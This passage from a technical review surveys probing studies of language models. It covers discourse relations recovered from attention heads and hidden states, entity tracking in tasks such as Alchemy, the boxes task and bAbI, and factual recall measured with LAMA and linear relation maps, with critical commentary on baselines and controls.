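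| BERT, best head | 35.7 | 45.3 | 33.0 | 45.2 |
| BART, best head | 39.1 | 41.7 | 31.8 | 41.8 |
| Untrained BERT, best head | 25.5 | 13.3 | 23.2 | 12.4 |
| Fixed pattern | 9.3 | 40.4 | 9.4 | 41.7 |
| Parser trained on the same treebank | 72.0 | 71.2 | 58.6 | 56.7 |

The fixed baseline for spans, a tree that always branches to the right, is weak, since even a network with random weights scores 25.5. BERT's lead of about ten points over its untrained version is better evidence that attention reflects document structure. This structure is concentrated in certain heads. On the RST Treebank, the median head scored 27.0 in trained BERT and 23.4 in untrained BERT. Huber and Carenini found discourse structure in much the same heads in versions of the models fine-tuned for other tasks, such as summarisation.

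The results for links are weaker. The fixed pattern for links is a chain in which each unit attaches to the one before it. In the museum passage, the chain gets two of the three links right, correctly attaching unit 2 to unit 1 and unit 4 to unit 3. BERT beat the chain by 4.9 and 3.5 points, while BART beat it by only 1.3 and 0.1. Even these leads are inflated, because Huber and Carenini picked the best head by its score on the test documents. They write that the models beat simple baselines by a wide margin, but this is true only of spans. They also acknowledge that the models' dependency trees strongly resemble chains.

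In *Discourse Structure Extraction from Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models in Dialogues*, Li, Huber and colleagues (2023) looked for a way to choose the attention head without using annotated structures. Their data were chats between players of an online game, annotated under Segmented Discourse Representation Theory (SDRT), a third scheme, which allows graphs as well as trees and has relations such as acknowledgement. They chose the head whose attention most strongly supported the tree extracted from it. BART scored 56.6 with that head, slightly below the 56.8 obtained by linking every unit to the previous one. The best head chosen in hindsight reached only 57.6. Training BART to reorder shuffled dialogues and then using 50 annotated dialogues to select a head raised the score to as much as 59.3, still far below the 73.8 of a supervised parser.

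BART's attention recovered about 20% of the links between units that are not neighbours, which a chain linking each unit to the next can't find. Of the links it predicted between such units, 41% were correct. But the models missed nearly all links that spanned more than six units.

### One label set for thirteen languages

Since most treebanks have their own labels, a probe trained on one usually can't be tested on another. *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set* (Eichin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by mapping the labels of 26 datasets onto a common set of 17. Concession and contrast, for example, both become "adversative", so the two readings of the museum passage get the same label. The datasets come from the DISRPT benchmark and follow RST, PDTB, SDRT or a dependency scheme. Together they contain 224,281 relations in 13 languages,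 and more than half of the relations are in English.

Eichin and colleagues probed 23 open models, all of them decoders, with between half a billion and 73 billion parameters. Their probes use attention scores instead of hidden states, since only attention moves information between positions. For each head, they took the largest score within the first span, the largest within the second, and the largest between the two. With L layers of H heads this gives a vector a of 3LH numbers, so a model with 32 layers of 32 heads yields 3,072. The probe is a small neural network with 512 hidden units:

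y = σ(W₂ tanh(W₁a + b₁) + b₂)

W₁ and W₂ are weights, b₁ and b₂ are constants, and y has one score for each of the 17 relations.

| Model | Mean accuracy over datasets |
|---|---|
| Aya-23-35B | 58.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 54.5% |
| Phi-4 (14.7 billion parameters) | 51.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 46.3% |
| BLOOM models | 38.1 to 43.8% |

Within the Llama and Qwen families, accuracy mostly rose with size. The best model, Aya-23-35B, has half as many parameters as the largest models but was trained for 23 languages. Phi-4, which officially supports only English, did worse than a Qwen model of the same size. Eichin and colleagues conclude that multilingual training matters as well as size. This is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways, and BLOOM did badly although it supports 46 languages.

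The study has no control task or untrained model, but it has a strong text-only baseline in DisCoDisCo, a discourse classifier that fine-tunes a separate language model. When Eichin and colleagues trained one copy on all the data, as they did with the probes, it reached 47.9%, 10.3 points below the probe on Aya-23-35B. When they trained a separate classifier for each dataset, the average was 65.7%, which shows that the text allows better predictions than any of the probes achieved.

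To study transfer between languages, Eichin and colleagues trained probes on Aya-23-35B with data from one language, from related languages or from all 13. Using all languages instead of one raised accuracy by 6.9 points for Turkish, 2 for Farsi and Chinese, 1.7 for French and 1.2 for Russian. Spanish gained 6.5 points when training covered the Indo-European languages. A probe trained only on English got 49% right in Spanish, 48.2% in Portuguese and 45.3% in French. Always guessing the most common of the 17 labels would score roughly 30% in Spanish, going by the label counts that Koto and colleagues give for the main Spanish treebank, so some of what the probe learned from English carries over.

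Transfer failed for Basque and Thai. The Basque probe scored poorly and gained nothing from the other twelve languages. Basque has no known relatives, and it isn't listed as a supported language for most of the models, including Aya. For Thai, adding the other languages lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. The Thai dataset is fairly large and contains only news and only explicit relations, so data from the other languages probably added little.

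Probes on single layers did best in the lower and middle layers, with accuracy levelling off around layers 10 to 15. In later layers, accuracy fell by 5 to 10% for the Germanic and Romance languages and by almost half for Turkish and Thai, though for those two it rose again in the last layer. Eichin and colleagues read this as a sign that the middle layers represent relations in a form that languages share, while layers near the output are more specific to each language. Koto and colleagues also found that BERT's best layers for relations were well before the end, at 7 to 9 of 12.

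### Discourse compared with grammar

In *Holmes*, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues used linear probes to test 59 models on 208 English datasets, 28 of them for discourse. The discourse tasks include coreference, whether a connective fits, and how far apart two spans are in a discourse tree. On average, probes did worse on discourse, reasoning and word meaning than on word forms and syntax. Waldis and colleagues suggest that grammar depends mostly on nearby words, whereas a rhetorical relation can link distant spans.

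*Holmes* used both of the main checks on probes, control tasks and description length. Selectivity averaged 0.31 across all kinds of phenomena and tended to be higher on datasets with higher scores, so the good scores are unlikely to come mainly from memorisation. Comparing discourse with grammar is harder because the tasks differ in how many labels they have and in how consistently people can assign them. The probes used only the last layer, where BERT's accuracy on relations had dropped from 0.65 to 0.59 in the study by Koto and colleagues. *Holmes* may therefore understate what models encode about both discourse and syntax.

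A model that ranks high on grammar doesn't necessarily rank high on discourse. Model rankings for discourse had an average correlation of 0.44 with those for the other four areas, the lowest of the five. On average, instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, raised a model's rate of wins over other models by 10% for word forms and lowered it by 1% for discourse.

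Encoders beat decoders of similar size in *Holmes*, mostly on words and syntax, and GPT-2 lagged behind the best encoders in the earlier study. *Worth Their Weights?* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison for discourse because it uses a matched encoder and decoder. When both were used as parsers, the encoder was about 15 points more accurate at attaching each unit of a text to the right place. The gap was similar for relations with and without a connective, so the encoder wasn't simply better at spotting connectives. It probably did better because an encoder can revise its representation of the first clause using the second, while a decoder cannot.

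### Cue words, topics and conventions

Still, connectives make the task easier. In *Worth Their Weights?*, every system did better on explicit relations than on implicit ones. The Thai results are consistent with this. Thai isn't listed as a supported language for Aya Expanse 8B, yet the probe on that model scored 76.4% on the Thai dataset, where every relation has a connective, compared with an average of 53.8% over all datasets. Adversative relations and enablement (goals and purposes), which English often marks with "but" and "in order to", were among the easiest for Aya-23-35B. Explanation, which Eichin and colleagues describe as needing implicit reasoning, was among the hardest.

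Researchers can check for this by scoring explicit and implicit relations separately, or by deleting the connectives. *DiscoExplorer* (Zeldes, 2026) helps with the first method by providing a web interface for searching the DISRPT data, now in 16 languages, by relation and connective. Deleting connectives may leave other cues in place. *Japanese Discourse Structure Analysis Based on Segmented Discourse Representation Theory Using LLMs* (2026) examines how far parsers depend on words such as *demo* ("but") and on sentence-final particles. Its hypothesis is that *ne* goes with acknowledgement and *yo* with correction.

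Models can also process a discourse relation at the connective itself. *For What Reason?* (2026) used probes and interventions to study how models distinguish causation from antithesis, a kind of contrast. Early to middle layers mattered most at connectives such as "so" and "yet", and higher layers mattered most at the final token, where the model makes its prediction. *Discursive Circuits* (2025) also studied how models process discourse relations. Such evidence about mechanisms belongs with the intervention studies.

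Shared vocabulary is another possible shortcut. An elaboration usually stays with the subject of the previous clause, so a probe could predict elaboration from repeated words. Attention-based probes may have the same problem, since the largest attention score between two spans could come from two mentions of the same name. A text-only classifier that counts the words two spans share would show how well word overlap alone predicts the relation.

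Another problem with pooling datasets is that some labels occur only in certain kinds of text. In the data that Eichin and colleagues used, attribution (who said something) is a relation in RST but not in PDTB, and corrections and interruptions come mostly from dialogue. A probe that distinguishes chats from newspaper articles can therefore rule out several labels without identifying the discourse relation. Testing on genres and datasets absent from training would reduce this advantage.

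The labels also depend on the annotators' rules. The probe on Aya-23-35B classified most comparisons as adversative, which Eichin and colleagues traced to datasets that do not separate similarities from differences. In *RAG-RST*, Sediqin and Argamon (2026) point out that the same two clauses can count as elaboration or background, depending on annotation convention rather than wording. When they gave a strong language model only the two text units, it reached an F1 score (a measure that balances missed and false labels) of 0.738 on relations and 0.794 on nuclearity. Adding annotated examples to the prompt raised these scores to 0.788 and 0.846 without changing the model's weights, so part of the original shortfall came from missing information about the annotators' rules. A probe learns such rules from its training labels, so some of its accuracy may reflect the annotation manual more than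 anything the language model computed about the text.

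## Tracking people and objects through a text

To follow a story, a reader has to know how its sentences relate and also keep track of where people and objects are. A sentence can change an object's location without mentioning the object. If a man is carrying a lamp, for example, "He walked into the attic" implies that the lamp is now in the attic too. An entity state is what is true of a person or object at a given point in a text. Researchers have used probes to find out whether language models record entity states throughout a text or work out a state only when it is needed.

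### Each sentence as an update

The idea of a running record comes from dynamic semantics, an approach to meaning in linguistics and logic. *Dynamic Semantics* (van Eijck and Visser, 2010) explains that this approach treats a text as instructions for updating a context, so the meaning of a sentence is the change it makes to what the listener knows. One way to represent this knowledge is as an information state, the set of all situations that fit the text so far. A statement is true in an information state if it holds in all of those situations, false if it holds in none, and unknown if it holds in only some.

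In an invented example, a key and a coin are each in either a drawer or a bag, which gives four possible situations:

| Latest sentence | Situations that remain (key, coin) | Where the coin is |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | drawer and drawer, drawer and bag, bag and drawer, bag and bag | unknown |
| The key is in the drawer. | drawer and drawer, drawer and bag | unknown |
| Ana tips everything in the drawer into the bag. | bag and bag | in the bag |

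The first sentence rules out two situations. The second changes the remaining two into the same situation. The listener now knows where the coin is, although neither sentence mentions it.

### Beakers and text games

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) tested whether models represent information states. They fine-tuned small versions of two encoder-decoder models, BART (139 million parameters) and T5 (220 million), to continue two kinds of text. They then froze each encoder and trained probes on its hidden states.

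Each Alchemy text lists the coloured liquids in seven beakers, then gives human-written instructions for pouring, draining and mixing them. TextWorld consists of transcripts of a text adventure game in which a player explores rooms and handles objects. Some facts in the game are unknown because the player hasn't come across them yet.

For Alchemy, the probe looked for a beaker's current contents in the tokens that had described its original contents. This could work because the opening tokens in an encoder can take in the effects of later instructions. Li and colleagues averaged the hidden states of these tokens into a vector h. They also passed every candidate description, such as "the second beaker has 3 green", through the same encoder and averaged its hidden states into a vector e. The probe learned a matrix W and a constant vector b, and chose the candidate with the highest

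score = e · (Wh + b)

For TextWorld, a similar probe averaged over all mentions of an object and labelled each statement about it as true, false or unknown. The table gives the percentage of entities (and, in TextWorld, pairs of entities) for which the probe got every fact right.

| Source of the prediction | Alchemy | TextWorld |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 75.0% | 95.2% |
| T5 | 75.5% | 96.9% |
| T5 without fine-tuning on these texts | 74.1% | 94.3% |
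| Untrained network | 64.9% | 74.5% |
| Assuming that nothing has changed | 62.7% | 74.1% |
| Always guessing the most common final state | 32.4% | 81.8% |

T5 did nearly as well without fine-tuning, so most of what the probe found came from the original training on general text. Getting every entity in a text right at once was much harder. With T5, the probe did this for 14.3% of states in Alchemy and 53.8% in TextWorld.

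Li and colleagues also tested the probe on tokens that refer to the wrong object, which they compare to a control task. In Alchemy, the tokens for one beaker were of little use for reading the state of another. In TextWorld, reading an object's state from the mentions of a different object lowered the score by only one to three percentage points. Perhaps each mention there carries information about the whole scene, but many of the facts are also easy to guess, as the 81.8% baseline shows.

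They then used activation patching to test whether the decoder uses this information. They wrote two texts with the same opening, one ending with an instruction that emptied the first beaker and the other with one that emptied the second. In the first text's hidden states, they replaced those for the second beaker's description with the corresponding states from the other text. A decoder that relies on the encoded contents should then treat both beakers as empty and leave them alone. With BART, 57.7% of the instructions generated from the mixed states did so, compared with 20.4% and 16.1% from the two unmixed texts. With T5, the figures were 75.4%, 37.9% and 29.1%.

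The decoder evidently uses information stored in a beaker's tokens. But each beaker in this experiment changed only once, when it was completely drained. The result shows that the tokens can convey that a beaker is empty, but not whether they can convey the combined effects of several instructions.

### What the beaker probe got right

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, looked at which beakers made up the 75%. An instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so 62.7% of the states were the same as at the start, and the probe could read these off the original description. Another 24.9% were beakers that had held liquid and were now empty. An instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker" often reveals this without knowing what the beaker held. Only the remaining 12.4% required combining the original contents with later changes. The probe got 86.8% of the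 two easy groups right and 3.1% of the hard one.

An error analysis by Li and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Their probe on BART was wrong about 13.3% of unchanged beakers and 44.6% of changed ones. If it was wrong about almost all the beakers with new contents, it must have been right about roughly 80% of the emptied ones. Its wrong predictions were all either the original contents or "empty", so it seems to have learned to choose between those two.

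The linear probe may have missed information stored in a more complicated form. When Li and colleagues trained a BART decoder to write out the final contents from the encoder's hidden states, it got all seven beakers right in 53.5% of cases, compared with 7.55% for the linear probe. With a randomly initialised model, the figure was 0%. But a whole decoder could do some of the tracking itself, even if the hidden states only preserved the instructions.

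*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) tested this through BART's behaviour. After the same fine-tuning on Alchemy, BART had to choose the most likely next instruction from a list that included impossible ones. It chose a possible instruction 48% of the time, compared with about 46% for a random choice. When training also required BART to write out the state of the beakers, the figure rose to between 70 and 74%. In the patching experiment, 96.2% of BART's instructions after a single draining left the drained beaker alone, but that test was easier because BART had only one beaker to avoid and the latest instruction had named it.

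### The boxes task

Kim and Schuster designed a task with fewer shortcuts. A text gives the contents of seven boxes, followed by up to 12 operations that put objects in, take them out or move them between boxes. The text then breaks off at a phrase such as "Box 1 contains", and the model has to name every object in that box and no others. No operation simply empties a box, so the model can't ignore what was in it before. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) uses the same task and treats boxes that no operation has touched as trivial, because copying the opening description gives the right answer.

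GPT-3 failed on the non-trivial boxes, but GPT-3.5, which had also been trained on computer code, had some success. The artificial format may explain part of the difficulty. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) instead used short stories and asked where an object ended up. A model with 410 million parameters matched people when it only had to give the right continuation a higher probability than a wrong one. On open questions, people's accuracy fell from 87.2% for the simplest stories to 65.0% for the most complicated ones they read, while two models with about 70 billion parameters stayed close to perfect.

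*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the boxes task to study how models do this. Its main results come from CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, both decoders. An invented text of the kind it used begins with a key in Box 0, a map in Box 1, a coin and a bell in Box 2, and one other object in each of Boxes 3 to 6.

| Operation | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
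|---|---|---|---|
| Opening description | key | map | coin, bell |
| Put the stamp in Box 1. | key | map, stamp | coin, bell |
| Remove the coin from Box 2. | key | map, stamp | bell |
| Move the key in Box 0 to Box 1. | empty | map, stamp, key | bell |

The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model should continue with the map, the stamp and the key. If it has kept a record of all seven boxes, that record might appear in the hidden state of the final "the", just before it answers. If it gathers only what it needs to answer, that hidden state should encode the contents of Box 1 but little about the other boxes.

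Tang and colleagues trained three sets of linear probes on this hidden state, with one probe in each set for each of the 100 possible objects. Global probes predicted which box the object was in, if any. Local probes predicted whether it was in the box the question asked about, and mention probes whether the text had mentioned it at all. In the example, the correct answers would be:

| Object | Global probe | Local probe | Mention probe |
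|---|---|---|---|
| Key | Box 1 | yes | yes |
| Bell | Box 2 | no | yes |
| Coin | no box | no | yes |
| Violin | no box | no | no |

Most objects do not appear in a given text, so the informative scores are those for mentioned objects. In CodeLlama-13B, the global probes scored below 0.3 in every layer, with chance at about 0.12, while the local probes got close to 0.9. The mention probes also did well, so the hidden state contains information about objects elsewhere in the text but does not clearly indicate which box they are in.

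### Gathering the answer when the question comes

Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the relevant information from the earlier text when the question arrives, rather than updating a record of the boxes as they read. The contrast between 0.3 and 0.9 makes the evidence for this look stronger than it is. The local probes' chance level of 0.5 assumes random guessing, but most mentioned objects aren't in the queried box. The invented text mentions nine objects, so always answering "no" would score 67% for a question about Box 1 and 89% for one about Box 3.

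The local probes' results on objects that were in the box are more informative. At the final "the", the probes found 63% of these objects, and 57% of their "yes" answers were correct. Earlier, at the box number, they found 36%, and 9% of their "yes" answers were correct. This is good evidence that the model assembles the answer late, although the probes recover it only in part.

A model could also spread its record over the text, storing a box's new contents at each operation. Tang and colleagues looked for such a record by probing at the box numbers in the operations. In CodeLlama-13B, the probes found 29% of the objects present, and 13% of their "yes" answers were correct. In Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 51% and 15%. But they probed only the last layer in this test, so they could have missed a record in the middle layers.

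Another possibility is that the model goes through the operations only after reaching the question, one by one in successive layers. In the example, Box 1 first holds the map, then the map and stamp, then all three objects. If the model works through these changes layer by layer, probes for the earlier contents should do best in earlier layers. Tang and colleagues found that probes for the earlier and final contents did best in about the same layers, which suggests that the model handles the operations in parallel.

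Transformers can learn to combine changes in stages. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes a method for rearrangements of a list in which one layer combines neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, the next combines the pairs into fours, and so on. Eight rearrangements therefore take three layers. Tang and colleagues suspect that the boxes task doesn't encourage this method because every operation names its object, so the model can find candidates by looking back through the text.

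These results call for caution partly because the models often failed at the task. For these probes, the researchers gave them the text without instructions or examples. Under these conditions, excluding empty boxes, CodeLlama-13B named exactly the right objects in at most 28.5% of cases. Llama-3.1-70B got 28.8% right when one operation had affected the box, but 91.3% when the prompt included two solved examples. The study therefore shows less about how Llama tracks objects when it performs well.

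### The removal tag

A model that looks back for objects associated with Box 1 still has to leave out those that are no longer there. Tang and colleagues first studied how the model adds objects. Attention heads find the earlier mention of the box and pass on its position in the text, and later heads copy the object found there. Replacing the hidden state of the final "the" with the one from a text with the boxes in another order made CodeLlama-13B name the object at the corresponding position. The model uses largely the same directions in the hidden state to pass on this position for both the opening description and the "put" operation.

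Removal works differently, in that a sentence describing an object's removal made that object less likely as an answer relative to the others. This happened even when the object was removed from a different box from the one in the question, although the effect was weaker. Suppressing the object everywhere is crude, but it gives the right answer in the standard task because each object occurs in only one box.

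To locate the signal behind this, Tang and colleagues trained probes to tell whether an object was in a box, had been removed from it or had never been there. In early layers, the probes could detect removal from both the object's token and the box number's token, but were more accurate on the box number. The researchers then projected the probes' directions out of the hidden states of one of these tokens, one layer at a time. When they did this to the object's token in early layers, CodeLlama-13B again named the removed object. Doing it to the box number had no such effect. For objects that the text had added, edits to the box number worked best. Probe accuracy alone would therefore have pointed to the wrong token for removal.

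A removal tag on the object itself should cause mistakes when the same object is also relevant elsewhere. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three situations that the original task doesn't include. The table shows how often the models wrongly left the object out, and how many of these mistakes the researchers could fix by erasing the tag in the single most effective layer.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B, left out | CodeLlama-13B, repaired | Llama-3.1-70B, left out | Llama-3.1-70B, repaired |
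|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text removes a bell from Box 0, but the bell is in Box 2 | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a coin, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| The text removes a map and later puts it in another box | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The first situation is a debatable test, because a reader might assume that the instruction named the wrong box by mistake. The second is fairer, and both models fail there as predicted. Erasing the tag helps less in the third, where the model must also recognise that the map was removed and then returned. Llama-3.1-70B almost always does this without help, so the tag can't be its only way of handling removed objects. Its 50% repair rate in the third situation is based on a handful of failures.

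### How much of the tracking the decoder does

Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, obtained very different scores from the same hidden states by changing what he put on top of them. The texts come from bAbI, a collection of simple artificial stories in which people walk between rooms, pick things up and put them down. In an invented example:

| Sentence | Omar's location | Who holds the lamp | Lamp's location |
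|---|---|---|---|
| Omar went to the kitchen. | kitchen | nobody | unknown |
| Omar picked up the lamp. | kitchen | Omar | kitchen |
| Omar went to the attic. | attic | Omar | attic |
| Omar put down the lamp. | attic | nobody | attic |
| Omar went to the hall. | hall | nobody | attic |

Liu ran stories with four people, three objects and six rooms through a frozen Qwen2.5-7B and kept the middle-layer hidden state at the end of each sentence. A direct probe had to predict every object's location from that vector alone. For the last sentence above, the correct prediction for the lamp is "attic", although the sentence mentions neither the lamp nor the attic.

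The structured decoders (separate programs that read the hidden states, unlike the decoder half of BART) divide the job up. They first predict where each person is and who holds each object, then apply a composition rule:

- if somebody holds the object, it is where that person is
- if nobody holds it, it is where it was after the previous sentence

Most of them also include transition rules, which score whole sequences of states for a person or object. Write yₜ for the state after sentence t. The score of a sequence is, apart from a term for the starting state,

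Σₜ uₜ(yₜ) + Σₜ [A(yₜ₋₁, yₜ) + Bₜ(yₜ₋₁, yₜ)]

Here uₜ measures how well a state fits the current hidden state. A is a fixed table that captures general habits, such as the tendency of people to stay where they are. Bₜ depends on the current hidden state, so a sentence about Omar walking can favour a change in Omar's location while everybody else stays put. Liu tested the decoders on 1,200 stories:

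| Decoder | Object locations right | Whole stories right |
|---|---|---|
| Direct linear probe | 42.0% | 0.0% |
| Direct, small network with all transition rules | 51.5% | 1.7% |
| Composition rule, small network, no transition rules | 46.2% | 0.1% |
| Composition rule, small network, fixed transitions only | 67.4% | 3.5% |
| Composition rule, small network, all transition rules | 98.1% | 82.8% |
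| Composition rule, network that reads the whole story | 99.6% | 92.3% |

The composition rule and the transition rules each achieved little without the other. Together they supply the information needed for tracking that a single sentence lacks. The transition rules carry forward earlier facts, such as that Omar was in the attic and that nobody has since picked up the lamp, and the composition rule links the lamp to Omar while he holds it. The decoder then needs to get only the latest event from the hidden states, such as that Omar went to the hall.

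Liu checked this by replacing the hidden states with the input vectors of the current sentence alone, which contain no information from earlier sentences and no computation by Qwen's layers. The structured decoder scored 98.5%, slightly more than the 98.1% it reached with the hidden states, so its high score is not evidence that Qwen tracks the objects. Results for other models fit this explanation, since hidden states from five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters gave scores of 97.2 to 98.7%. A version of the decoder that used only the sentences so far reached 97.3%, so its success does not depend on seeing how a story continues.

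The direct probe's score of 42.0% is more informative about Qwen, because that probe has no memory of its own. Random guessing among the six rooms and "unknown" would score 14%. But some of the 42% could come from the current sentence, which may state an object's location indirectly or make some rooms more likely than others. Running the direct probe on the input vectors would show how much the earlier sentences contribute, but this control was run only for the structured decoder.

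### Do the 2021 and 2026 results conflict?

Li and colleagues concluded that models represent evolving situations, while Tang and colleagues concluded that models don't keep a running record, but the two groups studied different kinds of model. In BART's encoder, the representations of the words that introduce a beaker can include information about everything that happens to it later. In CodeLlama and Llama, tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the representation of a box's opening description stays the same whatever operations follow. A decoder like these would have to keep any updated record in the representations of later tokens.

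The 2021 probe read each beaker's contents from that beaker's own tokens, while the global probes of 2026 had to find the location of every object in a single hidden state. If a model stores information about each entity separately, the first kind of probe could succeed and the second fail. Tang and colleagues looked for such separate information at the box numbers and got mostly negative results, but they checked only the last layer, and the removal tags were clearest around layers 5 to 10.

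The boxes task also leaves less room for shortcuts than Alchemy, where most beakers were unchanged or empty and the probe did badly on the few that were neither. In the boxes task, the researchers scored mentioned objects separately. The 2021 results support the claim that a beaker's tokens can indicate that it is empty, and the patching experiment shows that the decoder uses this information. The results don't support the stronger claim that the model computes new contents over several steps.

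On that narrower reading, the two studies agree fairly well. An encoder that marks a beaker as empty and a decoder that marks an object as removed both attach the result of an event to something the text has mentioned, and neither needs a complete representation of the scene. TextWorld fits this reading less well, because the probe could read an object's state almost as well from mentions of other objects. Kim and Schuster separated the beaker facts that a model must track from those it can guess, but none of these studies has done the same for TextWorld.

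## Relational facts

In bAbI stories and the boxes task, the text supplies the facts. A model can also complete "The capital of France is" when the prompt doesn't mention Paris, because it learned this fact in training. The fact links a subject (France) to an object (Paris) through a relation (capital). Researchers first tested models for such facts with fill-in-the-blank questions and later looked for them in hidden states.

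### Filling in the blank

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced a test called LAMA. For each relation, they wrote a template by hand, such as "[subject] was born in [object]". To test a model on the fact that Dante was born in Florence, they filled in "Dante" and left the object blank. The model ranked about 21,000 candidate tokens for the blank, and they counted the fact as known if "Florence" came first. LAMA only includes facts whose object is a single token.

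The largest part of LAMA has 34,039 facts from Wikidata, a public database, covering 41 relations. The table compares the larger version of BERT with a baseline that always guesses the most common object for the relation.

| Kind of relation | Example | Most common object | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| One to one | capital of | 1.8% | 74.5% |
| Many to one | place of birth | 23.9% | 34.2% |
| Many to many | shares a border with | 22.0% | 24.3% |
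| All 41 relations | | 22.0% | 32.3% |

The two one-to-one relations, "capital" and its inverse, were the only ones on which BERT far outperformed guessing. Petroni and colleagues regarded the scores as a lower bound on the models' factual knowledge, since a different template might have retrieved more facts.

But the scores can also be too high, because a model can guess. When asked where Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born, BERT ranked Rome and the correct answer, Florence, about equally, followed by Naples, Milan and Bologna. An Italian name is enough to suggest all five cities. Other researchers made a version of LAMA without such helpful names. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, report that the smaller BERT's score fell from 31.1% to 21.8% on this version, below the 23.8% for guessing the most common object. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on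 Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) lists further objections to this kind of test, including that models answer inconsistently when the question is reworded or negated.

### When the prompt learns the answers

To find better wordings, researchers began to optimise prompts on a separate set of training facts. AutoPrompt searches for the tokens that work best, even if they make no sense as a sentence. OptiPrompt, developed by Zhong and colleagues, replaces the words of the prompt with vectors and adjusts these by gradient descent, leaving BERT's weights unchanged. It raised the smaller BERT's score on LAMA from 31.1% to 48.6%.

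They then tested whether the prompts were retrieving facts stored in BERT or learning new ones from the training data. A simple classifier that used only the words in the subject's name, without a language model, got 24.6% of LAMA right. It got 62.0% on questions about manufacturers, because it could learn that products with "Chevrolet" in their names, such as the Chevrolet Impala, are made by Chevrolet. With prompts found by OptiPrompt, even an untrained BERT got some answers right. One AutoPrompt prompt for the position a person held made the trained BERT answer "bishop" every time.

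Zhong and colleagues called a fact easy if this classifier could predict it, or if either of two partly or wholly randomised BERTs trained on the same facts could. About 31% of the facts in LAMA were easy.

| Prompt | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt's advantage over the hand-written prompts almost disappears on hard facts. OptiPrompt keeps a nearly nine-point lead, so it probably brings out some facts that the hand-written prompts miss. Other patterns in the training facts could explain part of that lead, though. An optimised prompt is in effect a trained probe and needs the same controls.

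Using many hand-written prompts avoids this problem. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) tested models with varied prompts for each fact and found that the models hold more facts than the best single template reveals.

### How a model recalls a fact

Prompts show which answers a model gives but not how it finds them. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, summarise the common account, which rests largely on studies of decoders by Meng, Geva and their colleagues. For the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", it has three parts:

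1. Information about the subject gathers at its last token, "Davis", which is the first position where the model has the whole name. Feed-forward layers add what the model has learned about him, such as his instrument and birthplace.
2. Attention heads carry information about the relation, "plays the", to the final token.
3. Attention and feed-forward layers together bring out the object, "trumpet", at the final token.

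Later work found a more complicated process, in which several mechanisms at the subject, relation and final positions each make the answer more likely, and their effects add up. Small models trained on artificial data make it easier to study how the weights and embeddings store the facts.

### A linear map from subject to object

If the vector for "Davis" already contains "trumpet" in some form, the rest of the computation might be simple. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a single matrix and a constant could replace that computation.

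Write s for the hidden state of the subject's last token at some middle layer, and o for the last-layer hidden state from which the model predicts the object. For a fixed relation, the layers in between compute some complicated function, o = F(s). Near a particular subject s₀, a straight-line approximation to this function is

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀)

W is the matrix of derivatives of F at s₀, also called the Jacobian. It records how much each coordinate of o changes when a coordinate of s changes slightly. Multiplying out gives

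F(s) ≈ Ws + b, where b = F(s₀) − Ws₀

Suppose s and o were single numbers and the model computed o = s². At s₀ = 2 the slope is 4, so the approximation is 4s − 4. For s = 2.1 it gives 4.4, close to the true 4.41, but for s = 4 it gives 12 instead of 16. So a single map works for all subjects only if F is nearly straight over the range they cover.

Hernandez and colleagues computed W and b at eight subjects and averaged them. The resulting slopes were too small, in four relations by average factors of 2.5 to 4.3, so they multiplied W by a constant β:

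o ≈ βWs + b

β was chosen once for each model, and the layer was chosen separately for each relation. The map's matrix comes from the model's derivatives, whereas an ordinary probe is fitted to labels.

To score a map, they converted its output into a token and checked whether the model itself ranked that token first. The share of matches is the map's *faithfulness*. They tested 47 relations, using only facts that the model got right and comparing only the first token of the object. For GPT-J, a decoder with 6 billion parameters, faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of the relations. The ranges below are for different wordings of the prompt.

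| Relation | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Adjective to superlative | 92–93% |
| Country to capital | 84–87% |
| Athlete to sport | 78–81% |
| Person to occupation | 41–46% |
| Company to CEO | at most 6% |

Averaged over all relations, faithfulness was 59% with β = 2.25, 43% with β = 1, and 17% with β = 0, where the map ignores the subject and always gives the same answer. Maps from the subject's input vector did much worse than maps from a middle layer, so the earlier layers must add information that the name alone does not provide.

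### Why some relations fail

GPT-J could name the CEOs of 69 companies when prompted, yet no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried got above 6% on the company-CEO relation. They noticed that the linear methods did worst on relations whose objects are people or companies. There may be too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly at a single layer.

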